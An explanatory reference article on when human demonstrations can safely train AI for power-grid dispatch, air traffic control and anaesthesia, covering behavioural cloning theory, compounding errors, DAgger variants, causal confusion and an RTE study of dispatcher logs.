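# Which high-stakes tasks admit safe human demonstrations for training AI

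## What counts as a safe human demonstration?

Imitation learning trains an AI system on records of people at work. Each record, called a demonstration, pairs a situation with what a competent person did in it. A system that has learned from enough demonstrations should act roughly as those people would. This is appealing for dangerous jobs because the system does not need to discover by trial and error which actions kill someone. The size of this advantage varies between jobs, and between moments in the same job.

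An anaesthetist who slightly raises a drug infusion because a patient's blood pressure has drifted down is doing something colleagues do every day in every large hospital. The dispatchers running Spain's power grid had no such precedent when continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, it was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind, a collapse in which voltage rose too high. Three groups of generators, totalling about 2,000 megawatts, disconnected within 20 seconds, and four seconds later Spain had lost its AC lines to France and Morocco. Shunt reactors, which lower voltage, could have helped, but staff had to connect them by hand, and some 40% of their capacity was still unconnected when the grid collapsed. Nobody could have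 recorded a competent person handling such a cascade beforehand, because none had ever occurred.

### Copying, rewarding and judging

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Engineers can write a policy, or a machine can learn it. The automatic schemes that cut off customers during the Iberian blackout were written policies. They activated but could not stop the collapse because the problem was excess voltage. A learned policy is usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable settings.

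In imitation learning those settings come from people's recorded choices. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, treats the human expert as an oracle, a source of correct actions whose inner workings stay hidden. All the learner gets is pairs: a situation s and the action a that the person took in it. Behavioural cloning, the simplest version, looks for the settings θ that make the average mismatch over all M recorded pairs as small as possible:

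(1/M) × Σ ℓ(aⱼ, f(sⱼ, θ))

Here f(sⱼ, θ) is what the network would do in situation j, and ℓ measures how far that is from what the person did. For a numerical action such as a dose, ℓ is commonly the squared difference. Suppose the anaesthetist raised the infusion by 2 millilitres an hour. A network that proposes a rise of 5 adds 9 to the sum, and so does a network that proposes a cut of 1. Those two mistakes are not equally dangerous for a patient whose pressure is falling, but the formula measures only agreement with the person. This is tolerable under the assumption Santana states, that the expert acts optimally and the recorded data are enough to infer the right action.

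In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a scoring rule called a reward gives the result a number, and training shifts the policy towards actions that score well. According to *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of work on robot hands, the quality of the demonstrations limits what a copied policy can do, while reinforcement learning can exceed that limit if someone can define the reward and the system can practise a great deal. In a robotics laboratory, practice takes time and a person to reset the objects. On a live power grid or a patient, the consequences would be more serious. Reinforcement learning can also run "offline", using only existing records. However, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cites results in which policies trained on human demonstrations solved tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods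 could not.

In outcome judgement, people score how good a result is after the fact, without showing how to reach it. Training can use their scores as the reward when nobody can write one down.

### Safe to produce and safe to copy

A demonstration can be safe in two senses, which are easily confused. It is safe to produce if making the recording endangers nobody. Logging an anaesthetist's actions during an operation that would have gone ahead anyway meets this standard, even if the operation goes badly, because the logging did not add to the danger. Asking the anaesthetist to let the patient's blood pressure drop so that the log can capture a recovery does not. A demonstration is safe to copy if we would want the recorded action done again in the same situation.

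A recording can be harmless to make and still bad to copy. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB's) *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). In good weather, controllers there separated helicopters from airliners mainly by visual separation, in which a controller or a pilot keeps the aircraft apart by sight. NTSB's *Air Traffic Control Presentation* (2026) notes that the tower's controllers had a documented history of misunderstanding and misapplying the version that relies on pilots. A recording from an ordinary evening before the accident would probably have shown certified professionals doing routine work without an accident, but an AI that copied it would have learned the flawed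 practice too.

The Iberian blackout is a harder case. Earlier that day, operators damped swings in the grid by following a protocol shared by the French and Spanish grid companies. This also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. The recording is a good demonstration of how to damp swings, but much less clearly a good demonstration of how to keep the grid up that day. The 49-member expert panel reported almost eleven months after the blackout, and ENTSO-E (2026) attributed the collapse to many interacting factors, with no single cause. Whether an action was safe to copy can therefore depend on how far ahead one looks, and the operators may be unable to tell at the time.

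Recent imitation systems are built on the assumption that their demonstrations are worth imitating, according to *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), although earlier studies found large differences between human operators. Researchers have proposed filters to remove bad demonstrations automatically. Some score how smooth a movement is, and others flag unusual recordings. The audit found that filters using only the actions miss the structural defects that degrade a copied policy. Filters that flag unusual recordings could also discard the most valuable recordings of emergencies, because the right response to a rare event may itself look unusual.

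### Who can show and who can judge

Doing a task and recognising that someone has done it well are separate abilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method for tasks that people can't do but can recognise when done well. Raters, who needed no expertise, watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and picked the better of each pair. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Tasks fall into four groups, depending on whether people can do them and whether people can recognise when they are done well.

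| | People can judge the result | People cannot judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| **People can do the task** | Adjusting a routine infusion | Heading off a failure that then never comes |
| **People cannot do the task** | Switching grid equipment within seconds to hold the voltage | Setting operating rules for a kind of grid that nobody has yet run |

The routine infusion is the easy case because a trainer can both demonstrate the task and judge the system's attempts at it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a similar arrangement for video games, in which the system started with recordings of human play and people compared clips of its attempts while it trained.

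Preventive actions are harder to judge. A dispatcher who reroutes power because the loss of one line would overload its neighbour will usually see nothing happen for the rest of the shift. On most days nothing would have happened without the rerouting either, so a quiet shift is no evidence that the precaution was wise. Simulating the loss of the line can help, but people then have to trust the simulation.

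Fast voltage control presents the opposite difficulty. Anyone can check on a chart whether the voltage stayed within limits, but no person can do the switching fast enough to demonstrate it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes another obstacle to demonstration, a mismatch between bodies, as when a machine has many joints and a shape nothing like a person's.

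When people can neither demonstrate a task nor judge how well it was done, there are no competent actions to copy and no result to score until something fails. The table classifies tasks rather than professions, because a single dispatcher may do tasks from three of its four cells in one shift.

### Three jobs

The test cases are power grids, air traffic and anaesthesia. In all three, some mistakes are catastrophic in the strict sense that nobody can put them right afterwards.

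A grid dispatcher keeps electricity supply matched to demand and keeps every line and transformer within its limits. At PJM, which manages the grid for more than 67 million people in the eastern United States, dispatchers tell power producers to raise or lower their output and monitor over 88,000 miles of transmission line. They train for eight weeks a year, including simulations, according to PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026). *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) reports that people still carry out most control actions, talking by phone or radio to field crews and other control centres. Software typically checks every five minutes what would happen if any single line, transformer or generator failed, and dispatchers make the same check in their heads. If one of three parallel lines is out and the other two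 are each at 70% of their limit, losing another would load the last one to about 140%; in the paper's worked example, the software calculates 134.8%. The dispatcher first tries free remedies such as switching a capacitor, then costly ones such as ordering a generator to change its output, and cuts off customers only as a last resort. For the limits that guard against regional collapse, the US energy regulator allows at most 30 minutes above the limit, under a definition restated in FERC's *Order Granting Clarification* (2008), and in practice the deadline is usually 15 minutes. The irreversible error is to let a cascade start, in which one overloaded line trips, its power shifts to others, and they trip in turn, because people who depend on the supply can die before engineers restore it.

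Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, an air traffic controller's main duty is to prevent collisions; other services to pilots come after that, when workload allows. The controller watches aircraft on radar or through the tower window and tells pilots by radio to change heading, height or speed. Around airports, the FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* requires 3 miles between aircraft within 40 miles of a single radar antenna, and 5 miles further out. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), planning for a day's traffic can begin years ahead, but the controllers on duty work during the flight itself, and people carry the ultimate responsibility for safety. A controller who spots a conflict early has minutes to resolve it, but sometimes there is far less time. In the Potomac collision, the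 automatic conflict alert first went off 26 seconds before impact, with the aircraft 1.6 miles apart and converging. After a near miss, a new instruction can restore the gap between aircraft, but nothing the controller does can undo a collision.

An anaesthetist keeps a patient unconscious, free of pain and alive during surgery. The drugs that put the patient under often stop their breathing, so the anaesthetist must secure the airway and take over ventilation. The anaesthetist then spends long stretches watching heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level and making small corrections, usually with minutes to spare. A blocked airway is much more urgent, since a brain without oxygen can suffer permanent damage within a few minutes. Errors that cause such damage or death are irreversible. Many smaller errors are only partly reversible. Nobody can remove an injected drug, but an antidote may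 exist or the effect may wear off. The anaesthetist works directly on the patient and can feel a stiff lung through a breathing bag, whereas a dispatcher works through screens and other people.

Machines already assist in all three fields, but the records so far are mainly of human decisions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues described AI decision support in grid control rooms in 2025 as still at an early stage.

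### Five conditions

This reference uses its own test to decide which parts of these jobs could safely supply demonstrations. The test has five conditions: skill, record, coverage, safe production and transfer. A task must meet all five, because strength in one does not make up for failure in another.

Skill means that practitioners reliably do the task well. One brilliant rescue is not enough, because the training data also includes people who would have handled it worse. Practitioners can also be skilled at the routine part of a job but not at the rest. Anderson and colleagues found that experienced dispatchers can usually tell which way a control action will push the grid, but that estimating how far can be very difficult when the grid is in an unusual condition.

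The record condition is met when the data include what the person perceived as well as what the person did. According to Anderson and colleagues, dispatchers regard each piece of equipment as an individual, with its own sound, vibration and feel at the crank handle, and they also rely on conversation. A log may show that a breaker opened but omit the phone call that led to it. Such omissions can make a network learn the wrong action. For example, two patients may have identical charts, but one anaesthetist raises the dose because the surgeon is about to cut, while the other lowers it because the surgeon has finished, and neither chart records the reason. A network trained to minimise squared error will choose a dose in between, which is wrong for both patients. Santana suggests giving the network recent history to make up for missing information, which helps when that history contains a clue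 to what is missing.

Coverage means that dangerous situations appear in the records often enough to learn from. *Physical AI* warns that a network can match the recorded actions closely and still fail in use, because the demonstrations may not include the situations it meets, and its own small errors can carry it into situations that no person recorded. Researchers call this gap between recorded situations and those met in use distribution shift. There is no general answer to how many examples are enough. An emergency that always looks the same needs fewer than one that takes many forms, and no examples exist of an event that has never happened before.

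Safe production, which uses the first sense of "safe", requires that making the record add no danger. This requirement makes good coverage hard in well-run services, because staff work to prevent the situations most worth recording, and no hospital will deliberately create a real one.

Transfer means that the action stays safe when a machine takes it. In robotics, demonstrators cannot act directly as the robot, according to *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), so they use a control device, which may alter the action they intend. In a control room, a machine might copy the action exactly but lack the checks around it. For example, a pilot can query an odd instruction, and Anderson and colleagues describe dispatchers submitting their planned actions to a regional coordinator for approval. The recorded action was safe partly because other people could stop it. A machine that acts alone, or much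 faster, loses that protection unless someone builds it back in.

Operator logs, simulators and near-miss reports provide evidence on how well the three jobs meet these conditions. Operator logs routinely record a system's state and the actions people take on it during real work. Simulators let instructors stage emergencies that would be too dangerous to create on a real grid, in real airspace or on a real patient. Near-miss reports describe events that could have caused harm but did not, usually in the words of someone who was there. All three were created for purposes other than training machines. Utilities, air traffic services and hospitals keep logs to account for what happened, instructors use simulators to teach people, and staff file near-miss reports to help colleagues avoid the same hazards.

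## How does an AI learn by copying people, and how do errors arise?

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 anaesthesia records and wants a network that adjusts a drug infusion. For behavioural cloning, engineers cut each record into pairs of patient state and infusion setting, so a three-hour operation logged every minute yields 180 pairs. They set some records aside to check the network and fit it to the rest. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which training ignores the order of the pairs and uses each one as a separate example.

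Squared difference works for doses, but for a choice between separate actions, such as a left turn, a right turn or no instruction, engineers commonly use the log loss. The network gives each action a probability, and the loss for one pair is log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the action the person took. The loss rises steeply as p approaches zero. If a controller turned an aircraft left and the network had given "left" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, but if the probability was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

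Once the network is running, the patient's response to each action becomes the next state the network reads. The network's actions can therefore cause distribution shift, which a network that looks for tumours in a fixed set of scans cannot do.

### How small errors grow

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much worse than the expert a policy trained by copying can perform. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible), and let e be the probability that the policy errs at a step, measured in situations the expert met. The policy's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by up to e × T². This is because the probability that the policy makes a first error at some point in the task is at most e × T, and that error may lead to a situation the expert never met. Training gives no assurance about the policy's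 behaviour there, so it may receive the full penalty at every remaining step, for up to T steps.

If e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, a policy that got straight back on course after each slip would make about one bad step per task on average. The bound, however, is 0.001 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000. That is already the highest possible total for 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time. A policy that adjusts an infusion once a second reaches 1,000 steps in only about 17 minutes.

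The true figure for a particular task usually lies between those two. If a policy with these numbers can't recover from its first slip, it has a 63% chance of slipping at some point and spends, on average, about 368 of the 1,000 steps off course. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of T, so a better proof could not remove the square without further assumptions.

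In one experiment, a person steered a kart round a floating track in a racing game, and a simple controller learned to copy the steering. The controller kept falling off the track, and more laps of good driving did not help, because the laps were nearly identical and hardly any included a recovery. In a platform game, a program trained to copy an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, itself a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its records had no examples of starting right next to an obstacle. Records from well-run hospitals similarly lack examples of the situations that good care prevents.

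### What newer theory changes

For more than a decade the T² bound was the standard argument against pure copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the square is not inherent to it. Suppose training uses the log loss, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the expert's policy is among the N candidates that the learner could end up with. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

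8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where n is the number of complete recorded runs and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. T does not appear. If R is 1 for a patient who leaves unharmed and 0 otherwise, longer operations do not in themselves require more records, provided the learner uses one set of network settings throughout and not a separate policy for each step.

The proof works with whole runs instead of single steps. Until the policy and the expert first disagree, a run looks the same whichever of them is in control, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is also the same. An error measured on the expert's runs therefore carries over to the policy's own runs. This is consistent with the older result, because a policy that errs at one step in 1,000 will probably disagree with the expert somewhere in a 1,000-step run, which makes it a poor policy by this measure. Foster and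 colleagues showed that the number of complete records needed to do better need not grow with T.

The number of records needed grows with the reliability required. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 14,000 complete records for a shortfall of one percentage point, and 1.4 million for a shortfall of one in 10,000. A given task may need fewer, since the formula gives an upper limit.

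The assumption about candidates is harder to meet when the expert is a person. Foster and colleagues met it in their experiments by training one neural network to copy another of the same design, which is impossible when the expert is a dispatcher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot represent the expert, either because the model is too limited or because the expert used information the model lacks. Training step by step with the log loss can then produce a policy whose error grows with the length of the task, even when a nearly perfect candidate is available. In theory, another method avoids this growth, but it takes too much computation to be practical. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in language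 models learning arithmetic and mathematics problems. A model trained on recorded solutions matched its teacher when the teacher came from the same model family, but fell well short when the solutions came from elsewhere.

Errors also arise because some actions, such as doses and generator outputs, vary continuously. A network can match a choice between "left" and "right" exactly, but it will almost never match a dose to the last decimal. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a deviation that grows by 1% a step is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. This can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die away if left alone. In the proof, the records fit two different systems equally well, and any smooth policy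 that imitates the expert closely will destabilise one of them.

These are constructed worst cases. For stable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid the problem, and that sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. For unstable systems, they proved that no method using only the expert's records can rule out exponential growth in errors unless those records are varied enough. Air traffic instructions are mostly choices from a short list of headings and levels, so they seem less prone to this problem than infusion rates.

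### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

If the trouble is that the policy reaches situations the expert never recorded, an obvious remedy is to have the expert record them. This is the idea of DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and save the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
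4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

In the kart game, a policy trained this way stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Labels on situations the learner has reached can help more than the same number of labels on situations the teacher has reached. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compared two policies for robots retrieving objects from clutter, each trained on 26,373 labels. The policy trained on the teacher's situations succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the one trained on the learner's. Giving the policy trained on the teacher's situations more than four times as many labels raised its success rate only to 78.8%.

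DAgger also improves the guarantee, from e × T² to u × T × e, where e is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 5, our example gives 5 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 5, compared with 1,000 before. If the expert cannot repair the mistake, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears, so the guarantee is weakest for catastrophes. *Physical AI* notes that the guarantee also assumes that some policy available to the learner can do well in the situations the learner visits.

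Step 2 is the dangerous one because it puts a half-trained policy in control. The method depends on the policy making mistakes, which are harmless in a simulator but might harm a real patient. Having an expert watch and type in corrections does not help if the corrections never reach the controls. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) add in *HG-DAgger* that people give worse corrections in that position because they cannot feel the system respond. Some versions of DAgger switch control between the person and the policy at random, which feels to the person like a delay in the controls and can make them overcorrect.

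In Kelly and colleagues' version, the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe, takes over and steers back to safety. Only those recoveries are added to the training data. They tested the method on a road with stationary cars to weave between, first in simulation and then in a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. In simulation, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain cloning. They warn in a footnote that the method does not suit work in which the expert cannot quickly spot a dangerous situation and react to it. This rules out using it in an event like the last seconds of the Iberian blackout, but not during a slow infusion.

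Other variants save the expert's time by deciding automatically when to call for help. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the learner can act safely and hands control to the expert when it predicts the learner cannot. According to *Physical AI*, ThriftyDAgger asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree or when success looks unlikely. These decision rules are also learned, and if one misses a dangerous situation, the half-trained policy stays in control. DART slightly disturbs the system while the expert is in control, so that the records contain recoveries. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce the mismatch between training and use, but deliberately disturbing a patient's infusion would fail the condition of safe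 production. On live systems, then, DAgger is acceptable only if a person is at the controls and can react in time. This is a weaker safeguard than having a deployed system ask a mentor before it acts.

### Averaging

Even without drift, a copied policy can go wrong at the first step, in a situation that the records cover well.

Two aircraft are converging, and turning one of them 30 degrees left or right would solve the problem. Half the controllers in the records turned it left and half turned it right. A network trained to minimize squared error on these records would learn to keep the aircraft going straight, which no controller did, because that gives the lowest average loss. Going straight differs from every record by 30 degrees, for an average loss of 900. Turning left matches half the records but differs from the other half by 60 degrees, for an average loss of 1,800.

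Experiments have reproduced this. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot learned from 100 demonstrations of pushing a block around an obstacle, half passing on each side, but the cloned policy pushed the block straight into the obstacle. In *ABC* (2022), the recorded actions clustered at −1 and 1, but cloning predicted −0.07.

The usual remedy is to have the network learn a spread of possible actions and draw one from it. This works well with a short list of actions, since the network can give left and right a probability of one half each. Continuous actions are harder. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied networks that turn random numbers into actions. If the random number changes gradually, the action tends to change gradually too, so somewhere between "30 left" and "30 right" the network may produce actions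 that nobody demonstrated. To avoid them, the network has to switch from left turns to right turns over a very small change in the random number. A newer type of network makes averaging rarer, but its designers would still have to check how often it flies the aircraft straight on.

### Missing information

Now suppose the same radar picture appears 100 times in the records. Ten of those times, a pilot had reported a storm ahead by radio, and the controller turned the aircraft. The records contain the radar picture but not the radio call. A network that learns the probabilities perfectly will turn the aircraft 10% of the time, whether or not there is a storm. Over another 100 such occasions, we would expect it to turn nine aircraft in clear air and let nine of the ten with a storm ahead fly into it. More records of the same kind would only make its estimate of 10% more precise.

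DAgger only partly helps. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) found that asking the expert repeatedly was most useful when the expert had information the learner lacked, because the policy then needed examples from a wider range of situations. But a "turn left" label still doesn't give the network the information about the storm, so someone has to add the radio call to the network's inputs.

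The information behind an action can also appear earlier in the record than the action itself, because people take time to react and often respond to something they saw earlier. Across 90 simulated robot tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found that demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from the camera image ten steps earlier, and harder to predict from the current image. Policies designed to act on older images did as well as policies that planned a series of actions at once. A log that pairs each action with the state at the same instant may likewise match many actions with the wrong state.

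### Causal confusion

Adding information can make a copied policy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from video showing a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recorded driving very well, but on the road the network fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light stays off until the brake is pressed. With the dashboard covered, the same network learns to rely on the view of the road.

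Control-room records contain many such by-products of decisions. Suppose that after deciding to open a breaker, a dispatcher brings up a switching form before acting, and the log includes the form. A network trained on these logs could learn to open breakers when the form appears. It would score well on old logs, but it would not open breakers on a live grid with no dispatcher to bring up the form.

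When a copied policy relies on the wrong cue, that cue is often the person's previous action. If an anaesthetist leaves the infusion unchanged in 99 minutes out of 100, a policy that always repeats the last setting agrees with the anaesthetist 99% of the time but misses every change. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game in which networks given the car's recent path predicted human actions held out from training better than networks without it. When driving, however, the networks given the path covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). High agreement with held-out records is therefore weak evidence that a copied policy is safe to use.

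To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work from any subset of the available information. They then looked for the right subset, either by asking an expert about situations where the subsets led to different actions, or by letting the network act on different subsets and scoring the results. The first method required far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger. The second, if used on a real patient, would bring back the trial and error that copying was supposed to avoid. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses recordings of where the demonstrator looked to direct the network's attention, but ordinary operator logs rarely include eye movements.

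According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or the burdensome step of asking the expert during operation, and no fix has been shown to work for another form. In the robot controller the paper analyses, copying an input reproduces part of the correct answer exactly, so no amount of extra data would remove the shortcut.

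### Imperfect demonstrators

The discussion so far has assumed that the expert is always right. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who has a small chance of acting at random at each step, and a learner that must match what the expert would have done without these slips. If the learner has only records of the expert's actions, the number of records it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For a 1,000-step task with slips on 1% of steps, that number rises by a factor of more than 20,000. The growth is far slower if the learner can ask the same error-prone expert about the situations it reaches itself.

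The model assumes that errors are random, so it fits a mistyped dose better than a shared bad habit. When controllers at Washington National misapplied visual separation, their errors were not random, and asking more controllers there would have produced the same answers. Only someone outside the group, or a written standard, could have shown that the common practice was wrong.

People also deliberately settle for actions that are good enough rather than best. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this. Engineers list the things that make a result worse, and training pushes the policy to do better than the demonstration on every item. For a spacecraft landing, the items include distance from the pad and how fast the craft is rotating. A landing that is better on every item must be acceptable to the demonstrator, however that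 person weighs the items, so the method doesn't need to work out the weights. Plain cloning doesn't ensure an acceptable result, because a policy can match most of a person's actions and still produce an outcome that the person would reject.

The assurance depends on which measures engineers list. If they list only minutes of low blood pressure and total drug used, a policy could outperform the anaesthetist on both by leaving the patient awake. The main version of the method also learns by acting and scoring the results, which for anaesthesia requires a simulator. Shah and colleagues describe an offline version that uses only existing demonstrations.

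### How many demonstrations are enough?

Some methods estimate this while collecting the data. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the demonstrator's goal as unknown. After each demonstration, the program works out which goals could plausibly explain all the demonstrations so far and chooses the best policy for the most likely one. It then samples many other plausible goals and calculates how far that policy would fall short under each, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than acting at random. Collection stops once the shortfall is below a chosen limit for, say, 95% of the plausible goals, with a margin for sampling error. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, describes the result as an AI system that can determine with high confidence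 how many demonstrations it needs for a particular task.

That confidence concerns what the person wants. To calculate the shortfalls, the program must already have a model of how the system responds to each action, and for a failing grid or a patient in crisis, such a model may be the hardest thing to get. The program might learn from a few dozen routine operations that an anaesthetist wants the patient unconscious, stable and breathing, but if none of those operations involved a blocked airway, it would not learn from them how to clear one.

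## What can be learned from the logs of power grid dispatchers?

Grid companies already store much of what behavioural cloning needs. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, archives the state of its whole network every five minutes. In 2017, researchers from RTE and French research institutes tried to extract demonstrations of one task, relieving overloaded lines, from that archive. Much of their work was identifying which recorded actions were demonstrations of that task.

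### Overloads, layouts and the N-1 rule

Current heats a power line, so every line has a thermal limit, and engineers express the line's loading as a percentage of that limit. Power spreads over all the available paths, with more flowing through those that resist it least. A dispatcher therefore cannot choose which line the power takes, and one line can overload while its neighbour has spare capacity.

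Any step that prevents or cures such a problem is a remedial action. One kind is redispatching, in which the grid company pays some generators to produce less and others to produce more. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) cites an official estimate that congestion cost European grids about €4 billion in 2023. The other kind, changing the layout of the network, is much cheaper. Inside a substation, lines, generators and customers connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits one junction into two, which reroutes the power.

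Suppose two generators of 500 megawatts each feed a substation, and two lines connect it to a city, each able to carry 600 megawatts. The first line is shorter, so it carries 700 of the 1,000 megawatts and overloads. If the dispatcher opens the coupler so that each generator feeds its own line, both lines carry 500 megawatts and neither is overloaded. But a fault on either line now also cuts off the generator feeding it.

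Dispatchers must also follow the N-1 rule, which requires that the grid would stay within its limits if any single component failed. The routine five-minute checks described earlier test for this. Under this rule, the two parallel lines at 70% in the earlier example already need their load reduced.

### The RTE study

Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017), in *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support*, assumed that dispatchers act as efficiently as anyone could with the information they have. In formal terms, the dispatcher picks a redispatch ρ and a layout change τ so as to

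minimise R(ρ) + T(τ), subject to no security violations,

where R and T are the costs of the two kinds of action. The problem is hard to solve directly, since RTE can operate more than 30,000 breakers, and its simulators were slow enough that dispatchers could test only a few options. Copying past choices promised a shortcut. It also promised to capture knowledge that no database held. A dispatcher who knows that a breaker is in bad shape will avoid using it, for example, and a network trained on that dispatcher's actions might learn to avoid it too.

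The archive supplied about 485,000 snapshots from November 2011 to August 2016. Each gave the output of some 3,000 generators, the demand at about 7,000 points, and the way more than 11,000 lines were connected. None gave a reason for any change. Someone might have moved a switch to relieve an overload, to prepare for maintenance or to check that a breaker still worked, and all of these looked the same in the data. The researchers wrote two algorithms to infer the reason:

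1. Freeze the old layout. Take the layout at, say, 2 pm, combine it with the generation and demand recorded at 5 pm, and calculate the flows. If a line is now too heavily loaded, a layout change made between 2 pm and 5 pm may have prevented the overload.
2. Find the change responsible. Apply the recorded changes to the frozen grid and look for the smallest set that removes the overload.

To keep the computation manageable, they ran this on only the first six months of 2012, with 26 time gaps ranging from five minutes to 24 hours. The second algorithm tested changes at one substation at a time, because security rarely requires dispatchers to act at several at once.

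| | Number |
|---|---|
| Frozen grids computed | 1,163,940 |
| Unsafe frozen grids | 81,476 |
| Unsafe frozen grids with one curative action | 17,587 |
| Distinct curative actions | 3,266 |
| Lines overloaded in some frozen grid | 2,008 |
| Overloaded lines with a curative action | 964 |

About 7% of the frozen grids were unsafe, and for 22% of those the algorithm found a single recorded change that would have fixed the problem. In the other 78%, either the fix required changes at several substations together, or the line was just as heavily loaded in the real grid and nobody had relieved it.

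The 17,587 cases overstate the number of decisions, because one decision can be counted many times. With a six-hour gap, for example, a coupler opened at noon falls between the two times for 72 consecutive starting points. Even the 3,266 distinct actions may include some double counting, because the researchers counted an action separately for each line it relieved. Still, half a year of logs contained many varied switching actions that could have solved an overload.

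### Why an inferred motive is not a recorded one

The algorithms classified a grid as safe if every line was below 95% of its thermal limit with all equipment working. Dispatchers work to the N-1 rule, but testing that as well would have required simulating the loss of each line in turn, which takes about 10,000 times as much computation. In the case of the two lines at 70%, a dispatcher who changed the layout would have been acting correctly, but the algorithm would have found no overload to explain the change. The criterion also left out voltage, so it would have missed any switching meant to prevent a collapse like the one in Spain.

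The method can also mislabel actions taken for other reasons. If a maintenance crew's switching at 3 pm happened to keep a line below 95% at 5 pm, it is recorded as a remedial action. The frozen grid is also only a guess at what would have happened if the dispatcher had not made a particular change, since someone would probably have made another before the line overloaded. This guess became unrealistic over long gaps. When the researchers applied peak demand to the layout used at the quietest hour, the simulator often found no solution.

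A more basic problem is that each training pair matches a real dispatcher's action with a situation no dispatcher ever faced, the frozen grid. The dispatcher who opened the coupler at 3 pm was looking at a grid still within its limits and a forecast for the evening, but a network trained on the pairs would be given the overload that the simulator calculated for 5 pm. It could learn which switching fixes which overload, and so help suggest options, but it could not learn when a dispatcher would act or on what signs. The pairs are therefore not demonstrations in the sense used here.

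Donnot and colleagues acknowledged that RTE had no central, uniform record of why people took actions, and that nobody could observe what would have happened without those actions. They trained a network only to predict power flows on two small test grids, using simulated data. Its errors were about 1% and 2%, and it ran at roughly 80 and 450 times the speed of the simulator. They planned to train a network to mimic dispatchers next, with the simulator checking each proposal before a dispatcher saw it.

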